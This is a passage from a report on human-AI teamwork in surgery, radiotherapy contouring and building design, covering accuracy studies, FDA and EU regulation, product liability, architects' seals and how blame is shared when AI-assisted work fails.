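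This range would be much wider if the reviewer were better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If the surgeon rejected 90% of wrong outputs and only 10% of right ones, the team would achieve synergy at any AI accuracy between about 0.31 and 0.97. This may explain why the teams in the meta-analysis gained when the person alone outperformed the AI alone, while those in the first two rows of the table do not. The bird experts could evidently recognize many of the AI's errors, but the surgeons could barely tell good overlays from bad ones.

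The calculation is only an illustration, and *q* is its weakest part because it may differ from case to case. Images that mislead the AI may also be hard for the surgeon. If surgeons who reject a wrong output then answer correctly only half the time, and nothing else changes, the range for synergy shrinks to between 0.80 and 0.81. If the surgeon's and the AI's errors are unrelated, *q* should stay closer to its assumed value.

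On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so a rejection corrects a wrong answer but turns a right one into an error. With the same rejection rates and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the team would be right only 73% of the time. Surgeons would probably reject fewer outputs from such an accurate system, however, which would change *w* and *r*.

### Outlining organs for radiotherapy

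Radiotherapy provides some of the most relevant evidence on spatial work. Before treatment, a clinician outlines the target and nearby organs on a CT scan so that the beams can cover the target and spare the organs. An AI system can draw these outlines for the clinician to edit. Researchers can then compare an expert's outline with those made by a clinician alone, by AI alone, and by AI with a clinician's edits.

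*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared outlining by hand with editing AI outlines. Two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, first outlined the prostate and four nearby structures by hand. Two months later, they edited a commercial AI product's outlines for the same patients, without seeing their earlier work. A panel of three experts drew the reference outlines.

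The table gives the average Dice score for 25 patients, with the first oncologist's score before the second's.

| Structure | AI alone | By hand | AI, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate (the target) | 0.74 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.91 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.93 |

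For the prostate, editing improved the AI's outlines, but they still fell short of those the oncologists drew themselves. The teams therefore showed neither augmentation nor synergy, even though the oncologists clearly outperformed the AI. For the bladder, both oncologists' edited outlines scored slightly higher than the AI's outlines and their own, but a gain of one hundredth is too small to matter much.

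The edited prostate outlines look even worse when judged by the distance between edges, which Arjmandi and colleagues measured after excluding the worst 5% of points. For the second oncologist, this distance was 5.4 millimetres for the outline drawn by hand, 9.7 for the unedited AI outline and 11.8 for the edited one. The edits increased the overlap but left larger errors along parts of the edge.

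Automation bias is one explanation. Another is that the oncologists saw the remaining errors and judged them too small to affect treatment, which would be a reasonable way to save time. Arjmandi and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish between them. The study also included only two oncologists, who always worked by hand first. The experts presumably drew the reference by hand as well.

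The effect on radiation dose does not settle the question. When the researchers applied a plan made for the reference outline to the other outlines, the edited AI versions of the target were better covered than the hand-drawn ones. But this was partly because the AI had drawn the middle of the prostate too small, and a smaller target is easier to cover. When they made a new plan for each outline, all the plans met the hospital's criteria. They probably measured each dose within the plan's own outline, so a plan could have passed even if its outline left out part of the prostate.

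The two oncologists agreed with each other much more when they started from the AI's outline, with the Dice score between their prostate outlines rising from 0.78 to 0.89, but both moved further from the reference. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, reviewed 25 studies and found greater agreement in nearly all of them, especially for organs with clear edges. They warn that agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since people who start from the same outline can share its errors. Of the 25 studies, only Arjmandi and colleagues' explicitly tested for automation bias.

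*Deep learning based automatic segmentation of the Internal Pudendal Artery* tested AI on outlining a small artery that supplies the genitals. Across 30 patients, inexperienced physicians' hand-drawn outlines scored 3.1 on average, while the AI's outlines scored 3.7 both before and after the physicians edited them. This is augmentation without synergy, because the physicians did better with the AI than alone, but their edits did not raise its average score. An experienced physician considered 55% of the edits unnecessary and preferred the edited outline in only 14% of cases.

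Other studies show gains over manual work but leave open whether the AI alone would have done as well. *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* describes a trial that randomly assigned 97 oncologists in low- and middle-income countries to outline head and neck organs by hand or with AI. Among those without prior teaching, AI raised the Dice score by 0.02 to 0.10 for five of the eight organs. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer*, a multi-hospital study, the median score for the target was 0.745 with AI and 0.703 by hand. The gain was larger at the hospital where manual work scored lowest, from 0.639 to 0.753.

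How much a clinician can improve an AI's outline depends heavily on the AI and the organ. In *A blind randomized validated convolutional neural network for auto-segmentation*, ten clinicians scored outlines of the target for rectal cancer without knowing their source. They judged 94.6% of the AI's outlines and 94.0% of the reference outlines usable with at most minor changes. A clinician has little room to improve outlines like these, but far more room to improve a prostate outline with a Dice score of 0.74. Specialists still disagree about whether AI is better than clinicians at outlining both organs and targets, which Hope, Mundis and colleagues (2025) debate in *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate*.

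### Surgical images and building layouts

*Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar task on images from operations. Surgeons reach the pituitary gland through the nose and open the sella, the bony pocket that holds the gland and lies between the two carotid arteries. Twenty-four people, from medical students to expert surgeons, outlined the sella on six images, then saw the AI's outline over their own and could change theirs.

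| Group | Dice without AI | Dice with AI | Outlines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 0.66 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Junior trainees | 0.72 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Intermediate trainees | 0.72 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Experts | 0.73 | 0.75 | 39% |

With the AI's help, the students and junior trainees scored higher than the experts. This may be because the AI's outlines were better than anyone's and the less experienced groups copied more of them. If so, the experts would have scored higher by deferring to the AI. Khan and colleagues give no score for the AI alone, although getting one would have required scoring only six outlines.

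Their result may also overstate how much the AI helped. Participants always used the AI second, on an image they had just studied, and a second look might have improved some outlines even without AI. A control group that looked twice without AI would have shown how much the second look alone helped.

The evidence on whether human-AI teams do better than people or AI alone is weaker for building layouts. The HI-TAM study had no comparison group, and *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* reports counts of prompts and searches, which don't measure the quality of each group's designs.

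The table brings together the results on spatial work. A dash marks an arm that is missing from the comparison.

| Task | Design | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate outline (Arjmandi and colleagues) | 2 oncologists, 25 patients | Dice | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Artery outline (*Internal Pudendal Artery*) | Inexperienced physicians, 30 patients | Expert's score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
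| Head and neck organs (*Potential of E-Learning Interventions*) | 97 oncologists, randomized | Dice | Baseline | — | 0.02 to 0.10 higher for five organs |
| Lung cancer target (*Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation*) | Several hospitals | Median Dice | 0.703 | — | 0.745 |
| Sella outline (Khan and colleagues) | 24 people, 6 images | Dice | 0.71 | — | 0.78 |
| Office layout (HI-TAM) | 8 architects | Share of the architect's goals met | — | — | 57% and 70% for two of them |

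A study comparing floor plans made by architects, by AI, and by both together would be fairly easy to run. Architects could draw plans by hand for some building outlines and edit generated plans for others, and the unedited plans could serve as the AI-only arm. Other architects would then score all the plans without knowing their source, and a checker would count building-code violations. Architects have already edited thousands of generated plans for FLOORA, so its developers would mainly need to add hand-drawn plans and blind scores.

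The better results for creating content, such as writing and images, give some reason for optimism about such a study, but they may not carry over to layout, which combines open-ended design with strict constraints. A floor plan with a missing door may be unusable, unlike a paragraph with a weak sentence.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

A human-AI team can be less accurate than the AI alone and still be safer. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, five of them severe, and the team makes 110, two of them severe. The team is the better choice if a severe error is more than about four times as bad as an ordinary one, and cutting the wrong duct is surely worse than that. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) make the same point and suggest scores that weight errors by how serious they are.

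This argument works only if people catch the severe errors. In the sella study, eight of the 144 unaided outlines missed the centre of the sella, and none of those drawn with AI did. This probably matters more than the average gain in overlap, because a surgeon who opens the skull in the wrong place may hit an artery. But the AI was correcting people in that study, so the result is no reason to assume that a human reviewer will catch an AI's worst errors.

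Accuracy scores also don't measure time. In the artery study, the inexperienced physicians took 4.7 minutes per patient with AI and 10.8 without. Editing the AI's outlines was therefore faster than drawing by hand and gave better results. However, editing improved about one in seven of the AI's outlines, so each improvement took roughly 34 minutes of a physician's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the corrected errors were, which an average score doesn't show.

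Where the law or professional rules require a person to decide, a hospital can only choose between a clinician with AI and a clinician without it. The more relevant test is then augmentation, meaning whether the clinician does better with AI than without it. For the two oncologists' prostate outlines, this comparison favours working without AI, at least if accuracy matters more than time.

The AI-alone score is still useful in that case because it helps divide the work. The first oncologist in that study could draw the prostate and rectum by hand and edit the AI's outlines of the other three structures. The average Dice score over all five would be 0.902, compared with 0.896 for doing everything by hand and 0.852 for the AI alone. That would technically be synergy, but the main practical benefit would be the time saved on the bladder and hips. Choosing the best method for each organ after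 seeing the scores also inflates the result, so the hospital would have to test the arrangement on new patients.

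## Regulation and legal responsibility

Hospitals can't use most surgical AI on patients until a regulator authorizes it for sale. If the system later contributes to an injury, a court may have to decide who pays. Building design software needs no similar authorization, so the law focuses on the people who sign off on the drawings.

### How surgical AI reaches the US market

Most AI medical devices in the United States enter the market through 510(k) clearance. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* explains that the maker must show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a similar device that is already legal to sell. The maker compares the two devices' intended use, design, performance and safety, and may choose a predicate that is no longer on the market.

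Clearance usually doesn't require a trial on patients. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices can cite predicates (previously cleared devices) that had no AI. If a predicate lacks evidence, a chain of later devices can lack it too, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

Small losses of accuracy can also add up over successive versions of a device. In simulated use, the third version of the TruDi navigation system was only slightly less accurate than the second, but its error was nearly twice that of the original. The error was still within the specification.

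A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence about the device itself. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, describes premarket approval as rare for surgical AI. The paper proposes requiring randomized trials for any system that can start an irreversible action by itself.

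AI software also changes after clearance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA agrees to certain changes in advance, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their possible effects. For a duct overlay, the maker might plan to retrain the model on more inflamed gallbladders and release the new version only if it marks no more of the common bile duct as safe than the old one.

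Such a plan can include thorough tests of the model without covering how surgeons use it. If the retrained model makes fewer errors but in different places, surgeons who had learned where to distrust the old version will look for errors in the wrong places.

The FDA is considering how much weight to give human supervision. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper rates risk by what the device does and how harmful an error would be. A function that a clinician continuously supervises would be treated differently from an autonomous one. This distinction is reasonable if supervisors catch errors, but the experiments with wrong overlays give reason to doubt that they do.

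The FDA plans to prioritize guidance on AI and surgical robots in its 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It has fewer specialists to do the work. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to Reuters.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. It counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so one fault shared by several devices appears several times.

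Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Of all the AI devices, companies recalled 3.4% within a year of clearance. The comparison with other devices may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a recall in later years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in a largely overlapping set of 903 devices. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents left it unclear whether there was a study. The link was much weaker after adjustment for other features. Devices with unclear documents had 1.39 times the recall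 risk of devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no difference.

Recall rates differed more clearly by product type, with companies recalling 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of software sold alone. Surgical AI often belongs to the first group because it works with a robot, a camera or a tracker. Problems with how people used the device were among the most common in the safety reports and affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices.

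Neither study gives a recall rate for surgical AI. Ren and colleagues classify 77% of the devices they studied as radiology devices. A recall can be anything from a software correction to a withdrawal.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties beyond those in medical device law. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that guides treatment.

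Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system in a safe state.

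The requirement to stop in a safe state is hard to meet when a robot has a needle halfway through the bowel. The other requirements are easier to meet on paper. A maker could provide a manual, a warning about automation bias and an off switch, and surgeons might still accept most of the wrong overlays. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, although a regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

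These duties do not apply yet. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the duties for a separate list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (Mondaq, 2026) attributes the delay to the fact that the technical standards and the bodies that would assess products were not ready. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

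The AI Act requirements for medical devices may change. Germany and other member states wanted several kinds of product to follow only their own sector's safety law, with any AI requirements written into it. The Omnibus did this for machinery. For medical devices, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a more limited mechanism that lets the European Commission reduce AI Act requirements where device law already has similar ones.

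The Commission's separate proposal to reform device law, published in December 2025, would go further and treat medical devices much like machinery. If it passes in that form, Article 14 will no longer apply directly to surgical AI, and the duty of oversight will depend on what the Commission adds to the device rules. Those rules don't currently specify how to run clinical studies of AI devices, according to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*.

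Layout software does not appear to fall into any of the Act's high-risk classes. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, but not building design. The list of regulated products includes lifts but not buildings. A program that decides where the fire stairs go therefore appears not to be high-risk, although an AI component that keeps a lift from falling could be.

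### One wrong cut and three possible defendants

Suppose an overlay colours part of the common bile duct as safe, and the surgeon cuts it. The patient could blame the surgeon, the hospital or the developer. Hashimoto and colleagues consider all three in their white paper but note that there are few court decisions to go by.

A surgeon is liable for malpractice if a reasonably competent surgeon in the same position would have acted differently. Using AI doesn't lower this standard. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, on the grounds that doctors must verify critical information themselves. A surgeon who cut a duct without achieving the critical view of safety would have a weak defense, whatever an AI overlay showed.

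The hospital may be negligent if it bought an unsuitable system, did not install updates or kept using a system that was performing badly. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) explain in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that in England the patient would probably sue the hospital trust in any case, either as the surgeon's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care.

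The developer may be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn. A developer that has hardly tested a surgical overlay on inflamed gallbladders, for example, should tell surgeons so. FDA clearance is not a complete defence. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a 510(k) device, partly because the FDA had examined the device's equivalence to older ones rather than its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court barred most such claims over devices with premarket approval, which is harder to obtain than 510(k) clearance.

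Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate shared responsibility with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of protection line up. Their diagram shows two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. In the example, the developer might have trained the model on too few difficult cases and given no warning, the hospital might have skipped both a local test and the surgeon's training, and the surgeon might have trusted the colour. Correcting any one of these failures could have prevented the injury to the duct.

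A patient still has to prove what went wrong, which can be difficult. In one of the TruDi lawsuits, even the patient's own lawyers were unsure at first whom to blame. A developer's contract may also require the hospital to cover any damages.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A surgeon can be exposed to a claim after following the AI or after overriding it.

| | AI's advice was right | AI's advice was wrong |
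|---|---|---|
| Surgeon followed it | No injury from the advice | Possible claim: a competent surgeon would have noticed the error |
| Surgeon overrode it | Possible claim: a competent surgeon would have heeded the advice | The surgeon prevented an injury, and probably nobody will know |

In the experiment with mock overlays, surgeons followed a wrong suggestion or rejected a right one in about a third of their judgements. In a real operation, each of those errors could have exposed them to legal liability, although many would have done no harm.

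Following the standard of care offers some protection, but perhaps less than surgeons expect. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged doctors in hypothetical cases. Rejecting an AI recommendation to depart from standard care did not make doctors any safer from blame when the patient was harmed. The pressure to follow AI will probably grow as it improves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated system without good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

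Hindsight makes overriding a warning look like a worse decision than it was. Suppose that in 1,000 operations, a system warns surgeons before two real mistakes and 50 harmless cuts. A surgeon who overrides a warning is right 96% of the time, but only the other 4% can lead to a lawsuit. A jury that sees the warning on a recording may not learn about the 50 false alarms. Surgeons who fear this might stop for every warning, which would lengthen some operations, or avoid the system.

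### What patients have to be told

Before an operation, a surgeon has to explain its nature, benefits, risks and reasonable alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that the surgeon also explain what the AI does, how it might fail, how the surgeon can override it and what experience the surgeon has with it. The patient should hear whether the operation could go ahead without AI and what difference that might make.

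Surgeons often can't answer that last question, because few studies have measured the effect of surgical AI on patients. A surgeon describing a gallbladder overlay honestly would say that it may help them recognize the anatomy, that it is sometimes wrong, and that nobody has shown it prevents bile duct injuries. With some systems, even the surgeon can't find out the reasons for the output. The white paper warns that a patient harmed after an opaque recommendation could argue that their consent wasn't valid.

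Consent covers the risks that remain when everyone acts with reasonable care. A patient who accepts that the overlay may be wrong has not agreed to let the surgeon cut without checking. In the United States, a patient who brings a claim over missing information generally has to show that the information would have changed the decision. This is harder to argue about a minor display feature than about a robot that makes the cut.

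### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against a developer. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Proving a defect in AI software can require documents that only the maker has. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

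The maker's liability to the patient does not shrink when someone else's mistake contributes to the harm, a rule that matters especially for human-in-the-loop systems. If a defective overlay marks the duct as safe and the surgeon fails to notice, the patient can claim the full loss from the maker, who may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. A contract between the maker and the hospital can't limit what the patient may claim.

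Developers can still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may limit this defence. A wrong output also doesn't prove that the product is defective, because a court has to consider what safety people are entitled to expect. An overlay that is wrong in one operation in 1,000 might meet that standard, especially if surgeons do worse without it.

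The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. The German government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, patients there can't rely directly on the directive to sue a private company, although the courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Systems sold before the deadline remain under the old rules, unless a later update changes them substantially. Claims against surgeons still depend on national negligence law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in such claims when AI was involved.

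A layout generator is also a product under the directive, but a building is not. A tenant injured because of a missing exit could in principle claim against the software company. The tenant would have to show that the generator was defective even though its makers expected an architect to check every plan.

### The architect's seal

In the United States, a licensed architect or engineer must seal the technical drawings for most buildings, and the seal shows who takes professional responsibility for them. Architects may seal only work done under their responsible control, the legal standard for how closely they must direct it. The model law of the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards defines responsible control as the control over the drawings and detailed knowledge of them that a registered architect applying the required standard of care ordinarily has during their preparation.

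The words "during the preparation" matter for architects who use AI. Many state rules add that reviewing and correcting drawings after someone else has finished them is not enough. An architect who downloads a complete plan from a generator, checks it and seals it may therefore break the rule even if the plan is sound. The case for compliance is much stronger if the architect sets the brief, rejects early versions, moves walls and tests the escape routes. The rules predate layout generators, and regulators could decide to treat these generators as just drawing tools, like earlier design programs.

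Responsible control therefore requires more than approval. The experiments on reviewers suggest that approval alone is a weak safeguard. An architect who has worked on the design throughout knows which decisions need checking.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The collapse shows what can happen when professionals sign off on work that nobody has checked.

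The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one. If each walkway puts a load *P* on a rod, the nut under the upper walkway's beam carries only *P*, because the lower walkway hangs from the rod itself.

The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. One hung the upper walkway from the ceiling, and the other hung the lower walkway from the upper walkway's beam. The ceiling still carried 2*P*, but the load on the nut under the upper beam doubled from *P* to 2*P*. Federal investigators found that even the original connection had only about 60% of the strength the building code required, so the new one had about 30%.

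The engineers' firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but nobody had calculated the strength of the new connection. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the decision. Gillum had relied on Duncan to do the work, but the court held that he could not delegate the responsibility that came with his seal.

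An architect who seals an AI layout without checking it probably could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software either. The walkway case also shows how easily a reviewer can miss a small change, because the total load was the same in both versions and the two drawings looked much alike.

### Dutyholders in the United Kingdom

British law restricts who can use the title "architect" rather than who can do the work, and British architects don't seal drawings. The Building Safety Act 2022, passed after the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people, led to a dutyholder system for building work in England. Under this system, the client, designers and contractors each have duties and must be competent for their roles.

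Designers must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building constructed to their design would meet the building regulations. On projects with more than one contractor, the client appoints a principal designer, who plans, manages and monitors the design work and coordinates the designers. Software cannot be a dutyholder, though a company can. It is less clear whether the company that runs a layout generator could count as a designer, since it provides a tool and may know nothing about the building.

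The Building Safety Regulator must also approve the design of a tall residential building before construction starts. This applies to buildings that are at least 18 metres high or have at least seven storeys, and that contain two or more homes. The dutyholders must keep a digital record, known as the golden thread, of the design and later changes. This record could show which parts of the design came from a generator and who checked them, although the rules don't specifically require that.

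The 2022 Act gives people up to 15 years to claim over new work that makes a home unfit to live in. By the end of that period, the version of the generator that drew the plan will probably no longer be available.

Professional bodies have so far left responsibility with their members. The American Society of Civil Engineers said in 2024 that AI can't be held accountable or replace an engineer's judgement. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors went further with a 2025 standard that became binding on its members in March 2026. Surveyors must assess whether important AI output is reliable, record their reasons in writing and tell clients in advance when they will use AI. Requiring written reasons makes it harder to approve output without looking at it than requiring only a signature would, though a busy surveyor could still copy the same reasons into every file.

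### The moral crumple zone

Holding the surgeon who operates or the architect who signs the drawings responsible can put the blame on someone who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to a failure in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

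One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that the automation normally handled. They made serious errors, but she argues that blaming them alone ignores how automation had changed their job and weakened their skills.

A surgeon who has one second to stop a robot after supervising it for hours would be in a similar position, as would one who follows a wrong overlay that most colleagues would also have accepted. If lawmakers and courts assume that surgeons can catch such errors, developers have less reason to prevent them.

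The case for having one accountable professional is also strong. The patient or tenant knows whom to ask for an explanation, and the professional has a personal reason to check the whole result, including the places where one company's work meets another's. If responsibility is spread across ten parties, each may assume that another has checked. Something close to this happened in Kansas City, where the fabricator and the engineers each treated the design of the connection as the other's job.

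Much of this disagreement is about whether the person could realistically have found the error. Gillum and Duncan had the drawings, the training and months to do a short calculation. A surgeon looking at a misleading overlay may have a few seconds and no second view. It is fair to blame the surgeon for skipping the critical view of safety, which is within the surgeon's control, but much less fair to do so for not knowing that the developer had left inflamed gallbladders out of the training data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* similarly distinguishes duties that surgeons can't delegate from failures of software, hospitals or regulation, for which surgeons should not be solely responsible.

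### Ways to share the blame more fairly

Event recording is the least controversial remedy. A recorder would store the camera picture, the overlay, the software version and the surgeon's actions, so that investigators could see whether the system was wrong and whether the surgeon had time to notice. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a log may not contain everything that appeared on the screen. Surgeons may worry that recordings will mainly serve as evidence against them, although a recording could help them just as much by showing the developer's error.

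Credentialing would require surgeons to qualify on a particular AI system before using it. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend training on the system's known failures, its limits and when to override it. They suggest that a surgeon who uses a system without being certified, and doesn't tell the patient, could be breaching the duty to obtain consent. A certificate would give courts a clear standard, but if surgeons still can't tell correct overlays from incorrect ones after the training, it would only make them easier to blame, which would strengthen the crumple zone.

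Shared liability divides the cost of an injury among everyone whose failure contributed to it. Suppose a court awards 1 million dollars and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the surgeon. The developer then has a financial reason to spend up to 500,000 dollars on preventing such an injury, whereas it would have none if the surgeon paid for everything. The developer can also often prevent the most injuries, because one correction to the software reaches every hospital. But deciding the percentages requires experts and lawyers, and the patient may wait years for the money.

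No-fault compensation avoids that dispute by paying the patient without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Patients can't sue for damages, but they are paid for an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their treatment. An accidentally cut bile duct would probably qualify, whether the overlay or the surgeon was at fault. Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for this approach, because a doctor can make a reasonable decision based on advice that turns out to be wrong. They limit their argument to AI that gives advice, which excludes surgical robots.

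A no-fault scheme usually costs more in total because more patients receive money. Suppose 100 patients are injured and ten of them win $300,000 each, with legal costs of $100,000 per case, for a total of $4 million. Paying all 100 patients $60,000 each would cost $6 million, even without legal costs.

Critics also object that developers and hospitals have less reason to prevent injuries if they don't pay for them. A scheme could restore some of that incentive by charging each developer a levy based on how often its system contributes to an injury. The scheme would then have to investigate causes, but it could do so after paying the patient.
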